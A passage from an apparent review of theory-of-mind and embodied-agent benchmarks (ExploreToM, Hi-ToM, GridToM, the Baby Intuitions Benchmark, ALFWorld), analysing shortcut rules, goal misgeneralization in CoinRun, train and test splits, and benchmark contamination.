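For the rule test, they give a language model a small sample of questions and answers, balanced across question types, and ask it for rules that might predict the answers. They turn each rule into a program and run it on other items from the dataset. A rule counts as a shortcut if

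A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2,

where A(h) is the accuracy of the rule and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. The difference must also be statistically significant. They repeat the whole procedure three times.

The word test looks for surface features that go with correct answers, such as an option's length or how many words it shares with the story. For a feature Z and the correctness label Y, Zhong and colleagues calculate the mutual information,

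I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) · log [ p(z,y) / (p(z)·p(y)) ],

which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. They divide it by the entropy of Y (the total uncertainty about the label), so that 0 means the feature is useless and 1 means it gives the label away. If the average over all features is at least 0.15, they flag the dataset. For scale, with two equally common labels, a feature that matches the label 70% of the time scores 0.12 and one that matches it 75% of the time scores 0.19.

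Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed the audit, while OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed. The four that passed all include questions about things such as what people want, intend or feel. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder to answer by rule than questions about where someone thinks an object is. MMToM and MuMA-ToM also combine text with video.

The evidence against the four that failed is uneven. It is strong for ExploreToM, where two rules that ignore who saw what together answer 87% of the questions correctly. The first rule applies to questions about which room something is in, which make up 58% of the dataset. Naming the only room in the story, or the one most emphasised, is right for 98% of these. For the rest, naming the last container is right 72% of the time.

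The case against ToMi is much weaker. The two rules listed for it answer the reality and memory questions, which are controls not meant to require theory of mind. These controls make up a third of the questions, so the reported accuracy of 75% must also depend on some default answer to the belief questions. That accuracy is slightly below the 77.5% that Le and colleagues published for their own rules in 2019. They introduced joint accuracy because easy control questions inflate an average.

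One flaw in FANToM is that in some two-option questions, the option stating that the text does not provide the information is always wrong. Another rule answers "yes" to "Does this person know…?" if the person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation, and it is right 85% of the time. This rule is less obviously a shortcut, because checking whether someone was there is a large part of working out what they know.

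Zhong and colleagues call the four passing datasets "shortcut-free", but this can only mean that their search found no shortcut above the threshold. A yes-or-no dataset with balanced answers could pass even if a simple rule answered 69% of its questions correctly. The word test averages over features, so if one feature predicted every answer and the other nine were useless, the score would be only 0.10. The rule test covers only rules that a language model proposed. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and they acknowledge that others may remain.

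One of their own experiments suggests that a fine-tuned model learned cues that the audit missed. They had GPT-5 make small changes to stories in OpenToM and ToMATO that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". A model fine-tuned on the answers to the original kind of story scored 83% on OpenToM before the changes and 66% after, and its score on ToMATO fell from 88% to 74%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering lost only 8 points on OpenToM and 5 on ToMATO. Some of the edited stories were ambiguous, but both models were tested on the same ones, so ambiguity alone does not easily explain why one lost two to three times as much as the other.

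### The Hi-ToM rule, and whether tracking exits is cheating

For Hi-ToM, the rule is to find the outermost person in the question, meaning the one whose thoughts it asks about directly, and give the object's location when that person left. Zhong and colleagues report that this is right for 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. Consider a one-chapter story in the style of Hi-ToM, without false claims. Five people enter a workshop where a pear is in a crate, and then they leave in this order:

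| Person leaving | What they do first | Where the pear is when they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Moves the pear to a suitcase | Suitcase |
| Ben | Nothing | Suitcase |
| Cara | Moves the pear to a drawer | Drawer |
| Dov | Nothing | Drawer |
| Ella | Moves the pear to a chest | Chest |

The answer to "Where does Ben think Ella thinks Cara thinks Dov thinks the pear is?" is the suitcase. Ben left when the pear was there and knows of no later move, so he believes everyone thinks it is there. The rule gives the same answer without considering Ella, Cara or Dov.

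The reversed question is where Ella thinks Dov thinks Cara thinks Ben thinks the pear is. Ella was the last to leave, so the rule gives the chest. But Ella, Dov and Cara all saw Ben leave while the pear was in the suitcase, so the right answer is the suitcase. Under Hi-ToM's assumptions, the correct answer in a story without claims is always where the object was when the first of the named people left. The rule gives that answer only if the outermost person left first or the object stayed put between the two departures. If the names are in random order, as Hi-ToM's designers describe, that should happen in fewer than half of the fourth-order questions, so the reported 99% is puzzling. Either the questions are less random than the description suggests, or the program that Zhong and colleagues ran differs from their one-line summary.

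An even simpler rule would explain why the hardest questions can become the easiest. The rule is to answer with the object's location at the time the first person left, whoever that was. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so the first to leave is among them 80% of the time. The rule's expected accuracy is calculated by assuming that each person has an even chance of moving the object, always to a new container, and that no one makes false claims. The table compares it with the accuracy of a model that Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained only on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions.

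| Order of question | "Where it was when the first person left" | Model trained on fourth-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | 35.0% |
| Second | 61% | 52.5% |
| Third | 78% | 73.3% |
| Fourth | 90% | 85.8% |

The similarity shows that rising accuracy on harder questions can have a simple explanation. It does not prove that the model learned this rule, especially since the calculation leaves out the false claims found in half of Hi-ToM's stories. The model had also become much worse at first-order questions, the simplest kind of belief question, on which it scored 65.8% before this training.

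Not every rule about exits is a shortcut. For a first-order question, asking where the object was when Sally left is how one works out what Sally believes, and a child who does this has passed the test. Applied to a fourth-order question, the same rule ignores three of the four people, and a rule based on when the first person left ignores all four. By the criterion Le and colleagues used, only the last is clearly a shortcut.

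The complete rule, "when the first of the named people left", is the hardest to classify. It uses every name and is always right in stories without claims. Someone could derive it by thinking about what each person saw, but a model could also find it by trial and error during training.

To distinguish these two possibilities, a test needs stories in which someone leaves the room but still learns about the move, by watching through a window or hearing about it later, or stays but misses it while looking at a phone. Shapira and colleagues included such changes in 2023, along with others such as making a container transparent, and the accuracy of the models they tested fell. ExploreToM's secret watchers and distracted bystanders serve the same purpose. Adding them to its stories about moving objects between containers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 25% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 18% to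 0%. They made little difference in some other groups of stories, and the search had selected all the stories for difficulty, so these figures are only suggestive.

### Training on stories with shortcuts

To see what models learn from stories with shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the answers, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it. They then tested the models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range across the three methods.

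| Model | ExploreToM before | After | Hi-ToM before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.5 | 93.2–96.4 | 38.5 | 31.3–32.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.0 | 94.3–96.1 | 43.6 | 34.0–35.3 |

The models became nearly perfect on one test and worse on the other, whichever method the researchers used. The larger model had no real advantage after training, which is consistent with both having learned something simple. When language models rated the written reasoning, its score for logical consistency also fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10.

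This is good evidence that a high ExploreToM score after training means little. It is weaker evidence that the training damaged the models' theory of mind, because Hi-ToM itself failed the audit, so a high or low score on it is hard to interpret. Sclar and colleagues, who created ExploreToM, also got the opposite result. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 ExploreToM examples, its accuracy rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 68% to 95% on ToMi. They used a different model and balanced the types of question. In a separate experiment, they found that the gain on ToMi depended on having enough stories in which beliefs differ. The choice of training stories may therefore matter as much as the generator that produced them.

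A year before Zhong and colleagues, Sarangi and Salam had reached a similar conclusion, that small models do not learn a general theory of mind when trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind datasets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, which produced seven models. Scores rose sharply on the datasets used in training. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the 59.2% that the original model got when asked to reason step by step. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%, but the model got no better at listing the people who knew something in the same kind of conversation.

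Both studies found that training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM, and that training on Hi-ToM made the higher-order questions easier than the lower-order ones. They differ on how far these results are due to the training data. Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on OpenToM, using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. They take this as evidence that small models can learn a transferable skill from better data. The evidence is modest, because the first gain is small and the second is on a dataset they had flagged themselves. Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets that later failed the audit, so their results support only the claim that small models do not learn a general theory of mind from these three datasets, which is narrower than the claim in their title.

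Zhong and colleagues consider the flagged datasets acceptable for evaluation, as long as nobody trains on them. That is reasonable for a model that has never seen such stories in training, but a little exposure makes the scores meaningless. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models on 2,000 examples from Hi-ToM's public generator and 1,200 from ExploreToM, each consisting of a story and a question. The training data included no fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, yet a model with only half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 86% on them, while GPT-4o scored 46%. A slightly larger model nearly doubled its overall Hi-ToM score, and its written answers became 88% shorter. Fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

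## Grid worlds: simulated false-belief tests and the positional rules that can pass them

A written false-belief story states who left the room and what happened while they were away. In 2023, Ma and colleagues argued for putting the model in a simulated scene instead, where it has to work out from positions and movements what each agent could see.

### The case for simulated scenes

Part of Ma and colleagues' argument is that stories reduce a scene to high-level events such as "Sally entered the kitchen" and leave out distances, paths and lines of sight. Of the 21 benchmarks they reviewed, only three had the tested model act in an environment rather than watch or read about one.

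Simulated tests can also help limit contamination and shortcuts. Designers can build scenes that are unlikely to be in any training data and keep some environments back for testing, as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark does. A program can randomise the layout, the starting state and the agents' actions on a large scale, so that no surface feature has to correlate with the right answer. Ma and colleagues warned that this reduces the risk of shortcuts without removing it.

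A scene with a new floor plan can still follow the plot of the Sally-Anne story, and a model trained on that story may recognise it even when Sally is a red triangle and the basket is a room.

### The MiniGrid pilot

Ma and colleagues tried out the idea in MiniGrid, a simple grid-world program, with ten tasks of 100 instances each. One task checked whether the model could follow movements at all. The other nine covered short-term and long-term intentions, desires, perception, first-order and second-order beliefs, lying, knowledge and emotions.

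The tested models could only read text, so each scene became a long prompt. It gave the size of the grid, the column and row of every object, and the position, direction and possible actions of each agent. A map made of letters followed, then a list of actions with the agent's new position after each one. In one example, an agent stands at column 2, row 2 of a 6×6 grid, facing left. A grey key lies just below it, and a red box is at column 4, row 4. The agent turns left twice, moves forward two cells and turns right to face down column 4. The model must predict the agent's next action. The agent has moved away from the key and lined up with the box, so the answer is "forward".

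GPT-4, then the leading model, got 83% on the movement check and 95% when the prompt included a solved example. It did best on long-term intentions, with 91% without an example and 96% with one. It did worse on preferences, limited perception, missing knowledge and second-order beliefs.

The best result, on the long-term task, may also be the easiest to get with a shortcut. In this task, an agent always picks up a key, goes through a locked door and walks to an object, in that order, and the model has to name the current stage. Because the action list names each action, a rule that looks for "pickup" and "open" should get nearly every item right without any reasoning about what the agent intends.

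The belief tasks have a more serious problem, because a model may be able to pass them without tracking beliefs. In the first-order version, Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3. The model is given two maps, one showing the ball in Room 2 and the other in Room 3, and has to choose the one that matches Red's belief. In the second-order version, Green then shuts itself in Room 2 while Red finds the ball, and the question is what Green thinks Red believes. The correct map in both versions shows the ball in Room 2. If every instance follows this plot, the rule "choose the map with the ball in its first room" scores 100% on both tasks.

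According to the appendix, the designers can vary who sees the move and the order of events, and rule-based planners produced the data "with several scenarios". But the appendix does not give the share of true-belief instances, or state whether the right map is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so it is unclear whether every instance follows the same pattern. The instances are public in sled-umich's *2D-ATOMS*, with a file for each belief task, so counting the answers would settle this. Randomisation was weakest in the task closest to the classic false-belief test, whereas the short-term intention task had random room sizes, objects, colours and stopping points. The pilot was a proof of concept, which Ma and colleagues describe as neither exhaustive nor systematic.

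### The dominant agent and the food

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) warned about shortcuts in grid worlds in *Mind the Gap*. Their main example is an experiment that three of the four researchers had helped to run, modelled on work with chimpanzees. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes the original chimpanzee study. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee sat in cages facing each other, with food and two walls between them. The dominant animal normally gets any food that both can reach. When a wall hid a piece from the dominant animal, the subordinate got more food, which suggests that it took into account what the other could see.

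Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a grid-world version without the walls. A program placed the food and a dominant agent at random within a 5×5 area. The dominant agent could see everything in the half of the grid in front of it. A neural network controlled the subordinate agent and learned by trial and error. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food the dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant agent could see.

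In the drawing below, the dominant agent (>) is in the middle, facing right, and "s" marks the cells it sees, assuming it also sees the cells directly to its sides. A and B are two possible places for the food.

```
        1  2  3  4  5
row 1   .  .  s  s  s
row 2   .  A  s  s  s
row 3   .  .  >  s  s
row 4   .  .  s  B  s
row 5   .  .  s  s  s
```

The subordinate agent only needs to compare two column numbers. When the dominant agent is in column 3 facing right, food at A, in column 2, is behind it and safe to eat. Food at B, in column 4, is in front of it, so the subordinate should leave that food alone. If the dominant agent turns to face left, A becomes dangerous and B becomes safe. If it faces up or down, the subordinate compares rows instead. These four comparisons give the right answer for every arrangement, and none of them involves imagining the scene from the dominant agent's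 position.

The rule would fail if a wall hid the food from the dominant agent. Suppose the dominant agent faces right as before, with a wall at column 4, row 3 and the food just behind it at column 5. An agent following the rule would leave the food, even though the dominant agent can't see it. Labash and colleagues could have run this test, since the software they used could simulate obstacles.

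Aru and colleagues list potential shortcuts for four other kinds of experiment as well:

- Agents that watch a simulated false-belief test could go by positions and distances.
- Players in games of cooperation could copy the opponent's last move.
- Three agents that have to cover three landmarks could go by the starting arrangement.
- Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, could exploit statistical regularities in the play.

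They state that the agents might have used these shortcuts, and that they are not claiming the agents did. Later in the same discussion, however, they refer to "the fact that DL [deep learning] agents use shortcuts", which goes further than their evidence.

The original experiment does not settle the question. The best agent ate the food in 93.38% of cases where it was safe and left it in 99.3% of cases where it was not. Labash and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and for three of the four kinds of agent they tried, it reliably predicted whether the dominant agent saw the food. But an agent using the column rule would also have to compute this, so finding it in the network is compatible with either explanation.

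The agents could also have memorised the starting arrangements. Training lasted 20 million steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so there were at least 200,000 episodes. There were about 26,400 starting arrangements for agents with a first-person view, and the final test used the same arrangements. Labash and colleagues noted that orientation and food position were enough to solve the task. They called the skill "level 0" perspective taking because the agents needed extensive training on the same task they were tested on.

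It is also debatable whether the column rule is a shortcut. In a world without walls, the dominant agent sees everything in front of it and nothing else. A rule that also handled walls, darkness and distractions would be hard to distinguish from knowing what the other agent can see. The weakness is in the experiment, which has no case where the simple rule and real perspective taking lead to different actions.

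### CoinRun: moving the coin

CoinRun, a video game unrelated to theory of mind, provides such a case. A character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on, and its generator can produce as many levels as needed. In every level, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right.

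Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, but they still avoided the obstacles, so the change had not simply confused them.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the result should be compared with a shortcut baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that moved or jumped to the right without looking at the screen. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and the blind program in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

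A wall marks the end of every level, so "go to the end" could still mean either heading for the wall or continuing in the same direction. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it. The part of the network that estimates future reward, however, gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to them.

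Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues had always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner. Agents there kept using the location as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. As with the star and moon pictures, more levels of the original kind would not have helped.

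### What a simulated scene has to vary

A false-belief test needs the equivalent of moving the coin. Suppose Green moves a ball from one room to another while Red is in a third. The table shows which of three simple rules would predict where Red thinks the ball is. Under the door rule, the answer is the first room if Red's door is shut and the last room if it is open.

| Situation | Red's belief | "First room" | "Last room" | Door rule |
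|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut | First room | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Door open | Last room | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Door shut, Red watches through a window | Last room | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Door open, a screen blocks Red's view | First room | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

With equal numbers of all four, each rule scores 50%. The room positions, agents' roles, wording and order of the answer options also have to vary independently of the answer, or one of them becomes the new cue.

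The first two rows of the table are for GridToM, a test introduced by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*. It combines 27 maps, two sets of starting positions, two orientations and six sequences of movements. Each combination comes in two versions, which makes 1,296 items. In both versions, a yellow agent enters a room, and a white agent then moves from one room to another. The only difference is whether the yellow agent shuts its door. Models get still frames from a video, a written account, or both. The table shows how often, in per cent, they correctly answer where the yellow agent thinks the white one is. "Both" means that the model got both versions right.

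| | Input | Door open | Door shut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Video | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 84.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing | | 50 | 50 | 25 |

If the test had used only the shut-door stories, GPT-4o and Llama would have had perfect scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the models relied too much on patterns learned from false-belief tasks. This seems likely, because the written account states that the yellow agent can see everything outside its room. If so, the models applied a familiar plot to new scenes, and the new environment alone did not stop earlier learning from affecting the results.

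Li and colleagues also report that some models did better with video alone, but GPT-4o's figures don't support this, because its gain on one version equalled its loss on the other. The right answer changes with the door, so a model that ignores the door and names the same room both times gets exactly one version right. Its two scores then add up to 100, as GPT-4o's do.

Doubao's perfect score is hard to interpret too. The text states whether the yellow agent can or "cannot" see outside, so a rule that only checks for the word "cannot" would also score 100%. Written stories have the same problem, which simulated scenes were supposed to solve.

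The second-order results are less clear, because the published true-belief examples seem to have swapped answers. In one, the white agent notices that the yellow agent's door is open, but the listed answer is the room it has just left. People scored 99.9% on these questions, so the mistake may affect only the printed examples.

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) uses up to four agents who move around a grid and share information, such as the ingredients of a dish. Agents can hear each other only when they are close together. For each scene, the model answers three questions, about what an agent perceives, believes and will do, so a wrong answer about belief can be traced to a mistake about perception. A program transforms the grid at random, shuffles the labels and picks one of 121 social settings.

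However, each of the five tasks has a fixed template, and the transformations do not change who can hear whom. In the first task, the main agent always stands close enough to hear a new piece of information, and then must choose whom to approach. The right agent to approach lacks two pieces of information, while the tempting wrong one lacks only one. A model can therefore always pass by choosing whoever knows least, apart from the speaker, even if it cannot tell who heard what. The models that Bortoletto and colleagues tested did much worse than people, so they had probably not found rules like this, but models trained on the generator's scenes could learn them. The rule would fail if the generator also produced scenes where the main agent is out of earshot and should make a different choice.

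Several newer tests require the model to act. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, describes NCP-ExploreToM, in which a model has to move objects and direct characters until one of the characters holds a given belief. If the target were always a false belief about an object's location, a model might still pass by always sending the character out and then moving the object. Including true beliefs as targets, and characters who can see from the next room, would prevent that.

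*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) requires models that take in images to influence another agent's beliefs over several rounds. It systematically varies how the agents interact and how much theory of mind the task demands. This can show which demands models struggle with, but ruling out a positional rule also requires changing who can see what while holding those demands constant. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated 3D households where each agent has private observations and limited means of communication. Formal verification of the goals guards against faulty tasks, but a correctly specified task can still have a shortcut, as CoinRun did.

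A test may contain shortcuts even if models score poorly on it. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan et al., 2025) found that models trailed people by 40.1 percentage points on simulated interactions seen from a participant's viewpoint and by 26.4 on those seen from outside. With gaps that large, the models are unlikely to have found an easy rule, but there may still be one.

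## Seen and unseen environments: the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and ALFWorld

A good score in unseen environments is stronger or weaker evidence of generalisation depending on how those environments differ from the seen ones. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a grid-world test of reasoning about other agents, uses new tasks at test time, whereas ALFWorld, a text version of simulated households, changes only the rooms.

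### Measuring surprise

Infants cannot answer questions about what someone wants, so psychologists often use the violation-of-expectation method. They show infants the same kind of event several times, change something, and measure how long the infants look at what happens next, taking longer looking as a sign of surprise. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, although the movement was familiar. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

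*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns this and similar experiments into short animations of simple shapes on a grid. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test trial. In the preference task, an agent starts from the same place each time and goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same location. The familiarisation trials therefore fit equally well with the agent wanting that object or simply going to that location. At test, the two objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new location, and in the unexpected ending it goes to the other object in the old location.

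A computer model watches both endings and predicts each next step. It passes if

largest error in the unexpected ending > largest error in the expected ending.

Random guessing scores 50%. A model that had learned only that the agent goes to a particular corner would rate the wrong ending as more surprising and score 0%. A model that predicts agents will go to the nearer object should score about 50%, as long as distance is unrelated to preference.

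### Old skills in new combinations

The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes, all of which end as expected. They teach the separate skills that the test combines.

| Skill | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring an object | Both objects are right next to the agent | The agent has to travel to them |
| Telling agents apart | A second agent replaces the first, with one object present | The second agent appears only in the test trial, with two objects |
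| Using a key to remove a barrier | The barrier surrounds the agent | The barrier surrounds the object, stands elsewhere or is missing |

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on 80% of these episodes and kept the other 20% for validation. Two of the networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next video frame. Judging by their validation errors, the networks had learned the training tasks, so an ordinary split would not have revealed their failures on the test tasks. The table shows their pass rates on the test tasks, in per cent, alongside the scores of a later Bayesian model.

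| Test task | Three neural networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents move efficiently | 82.5–88.8 | 96.0 |
| Agents prefer objects | 26.3–48.3 | 99.7 |
| Different agents have different preferences | 48.2–50.3 | 99.2 |
| Agents may settle for another object if the first is out of reach | 74.0–81.6 | 99.7 |
| Agents use a key only when they need it | 67.0–79.9 | 98.5 |

The 26.3% is the most informative score because it is too far below chance to come from guessing. That network had linked the agent's preference to a location, a rule that usually gives the wrong answer after the swap. The other two networks scored close to 50% on the preference task because they usually expected the agent to go to the nearer object.

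Some of the better averages also hide a shortcut. On the key task, all three networks were right at least 98.8% of the time when there was no barrier, but only 47–63% when they had to notice whether a barrier blocked the object. A network that always expected the agent to go straight to the object would produce both results.

Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, got almost everything right with a model that starts from assumptions about agents. It assumes that an agent picks a goal object according to its preferences and then chooses each action a in state s with a probability proportional to

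exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal if it starts with that action. The number β stands for efficiency: at zero the agent moves at random, and at high values it takes the shortest path. The model updates its estimates of both preference and efficiency as it watches. Suppose it starts with no idea which of two objects an agent prefers, treating every probability as equally likely. After eight visits to the blue object, its probability that the agent will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90%. Location plays no part in the preference, so swapping the objects cannot mislead it.

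Results on new tasks prove less about Tan and colleagues' model than about a neural network. New tasks prevent a network from learning the answers in training, but researchers who know the tasks can build suitable assumptions into a model. Tan and colleagues included a step that removes inaccessible objects from the agent's options, and one of the five tasks tests whether a model accounts for such objects. They also gave the model the exact positions of everything, so it did not have to interpret images.

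A later neural network had to learn more from data. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, reported that it achieved the best results so far on three of the five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. Their comparison must have excluded the Bayesian model, because that model had at most four points left to gain on any task.

The way a benchmark splits training and test data can affect results, even when benchmarks test similar abilities. *AGENT* (2021) also tests intuitions about goals and efficient action, but it uses many splits with smaller differences between training and test. Gandhi and colleagues note that networks trained to copy agents' moves did better on *AGENT* than on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

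### What "seen" and "unseen" mean in ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) converts household tasks from a visual simulator into text games. One game, quoted in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), opens with a list of living-room furniture, including an armchair and a coffee table, and the task of putting a pillow in the armchair. The agent types commands such as "go to", "take" and "open", and reads the results. The six types of task are moving an object, moving two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and heating, cooling or cleaning an object before putting it somewhere.

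The games fall into three sets:

- The training set has 3,553 tasks.
- The seen set has 140. Each repeats a combination of task type, object, destination and room from training, but the objects are in different places and numbers.
- The unseen set has 134. Its rooms never occur in training and have different furniture and layouts, though the object and destination may be a familiar pair.

"Unseen" therefore refers to rooms. The six task types, the sentence patterns for goals and the commands are the same in all three sets. To heat an apple in any kitchen, an agent has to find it, take it to the microwave, heat it and carry it to its destination. Using this learned routine in a new kitchen is a real skill, but success there is no evidence that the agent could plan a different kind of task.

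How unfamiliar a room is also depends on how the agent perceives it. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in the visual simulator and another on text, then tested both in the simulator with perfect object recognition and navigation. The visually trained agent completed 33.6% of tasks in seen rooms and 23.1% in unseen ones. The text-trained agent did better in unseen rooms, completing 34.3% of tasks there and 27.1% in seen rooms. Text leaves out colours, shapes and viewing angles, so fewer features of a new room can mislead an agent.

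### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The first text agent, BUTLER, learned by imitating an expert program. A single BUTLER agent handling all six task types solved 40% of the seen games and 37% of the unseen ones. With so few games, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 points, so the three-point gap is not evidence of a real difference. BUTLER generalised beyond its training games, but agents trained on fewer games quickly overfitted and then failed in both test sets, so the splits can detect plain memorisation.

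Differences in difficulty complicate the comparison, as they did with the rewritten GSM8K problems. A separate agent for cooling tasks solved 60% of them in seen rooms and 100% in unseen rooms. Being in an unfamiliar room presumably didn't help the agent, so the cooling tasks in unseen rooms were probably easier.

Language models later replaced agents trained from scratch. *Reflexion* (2023) improved on strong baselines by 22% by having the agent write notes on its failures and try again. The room is no longer unseen on a second attempt, and *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can matter. Its agent, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, solved 45% of 134 ALFWorld tasks without Reflexion and 90% with it. GPT-4o solved 66% without it.

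By 2026, much smaller models could do better after reinforcement learning. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters in seen environments, and it solved 66.7% of tasks in unseen ones. Also training it to predict the effects of its actions raised this to 76.3%.

Recent papers do not always test on unseen rooms. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) validates its agents on 128 games of the same kind as the training games. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes ALFWorld as 3,827 tasks, which is the sum of all three sets. *CAST* (2026) tests on the seen set, which is reasonable because its agents train on three other games, so every ALFWorld room is new to them unless the underlying language model has already been exposed to ALFWorld.

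### Whether language models already know ALFWorld

Researchers can be sure a test set is unseen only if they control the training data. Shridhar and colleagues could choose which games BUTLER learned from. Current agents start from language models pretrained on web text, which may include material from ALFWorld because the benchmark has been public since 2020.

There is no direct evidence that pretraining has exposed models to ALFWorld's test games, but other benchmarks have leaked this way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before any fine-tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test items word for word. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The 20 benchmarks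 tested were mostly sets of fixed questions and answers, and did not include ALFWorld. Exposure varies widely between models, so nobody can assume that a given base model is uncontaminated.

Low scores before training offer some reassurance about contamination. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 27% of their ALFWorld tasks before training and 92% afterwards. Anything it had seen of the games in pretraining was not enough to solve most of them, though it might have made them easier to learn. Qwen2.5's results on MATH are a reason for caution, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the concern about contamination to Qwen 3.

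ALFWorld would allow a more direct test, because the agent often has to search for an object. A model that had memorised a game would go straight to the right drawer more often than one relying only on common sense about where people keep things.

Exposure through fine-tuning is much better documented. Fu and colleagues examined two agents, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, whose training data openly include ALFWorld. Only 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 training samples, about 2%, were from ALFWorld. When Agent-FLAN was retrained without them, the share of ALFWorld tasks it solved fell from 67.2% to 1.5%, so nearly all of its success there depended on having practised in that environment.

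Fu and colleagues then reworded the commands in both the instructions and the game, so an agent only had to use the commands it had just been given. The table shows success rates in per cent for three agents based on Llama 3 8B. The last, AgentRefine, had never trained on ALFWorld.

| Change | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "heat … with" becomes "heat … using" (also for "cool" and "clean") | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
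| "go to" becomes "move to" | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| No space between an object's name and its number | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |

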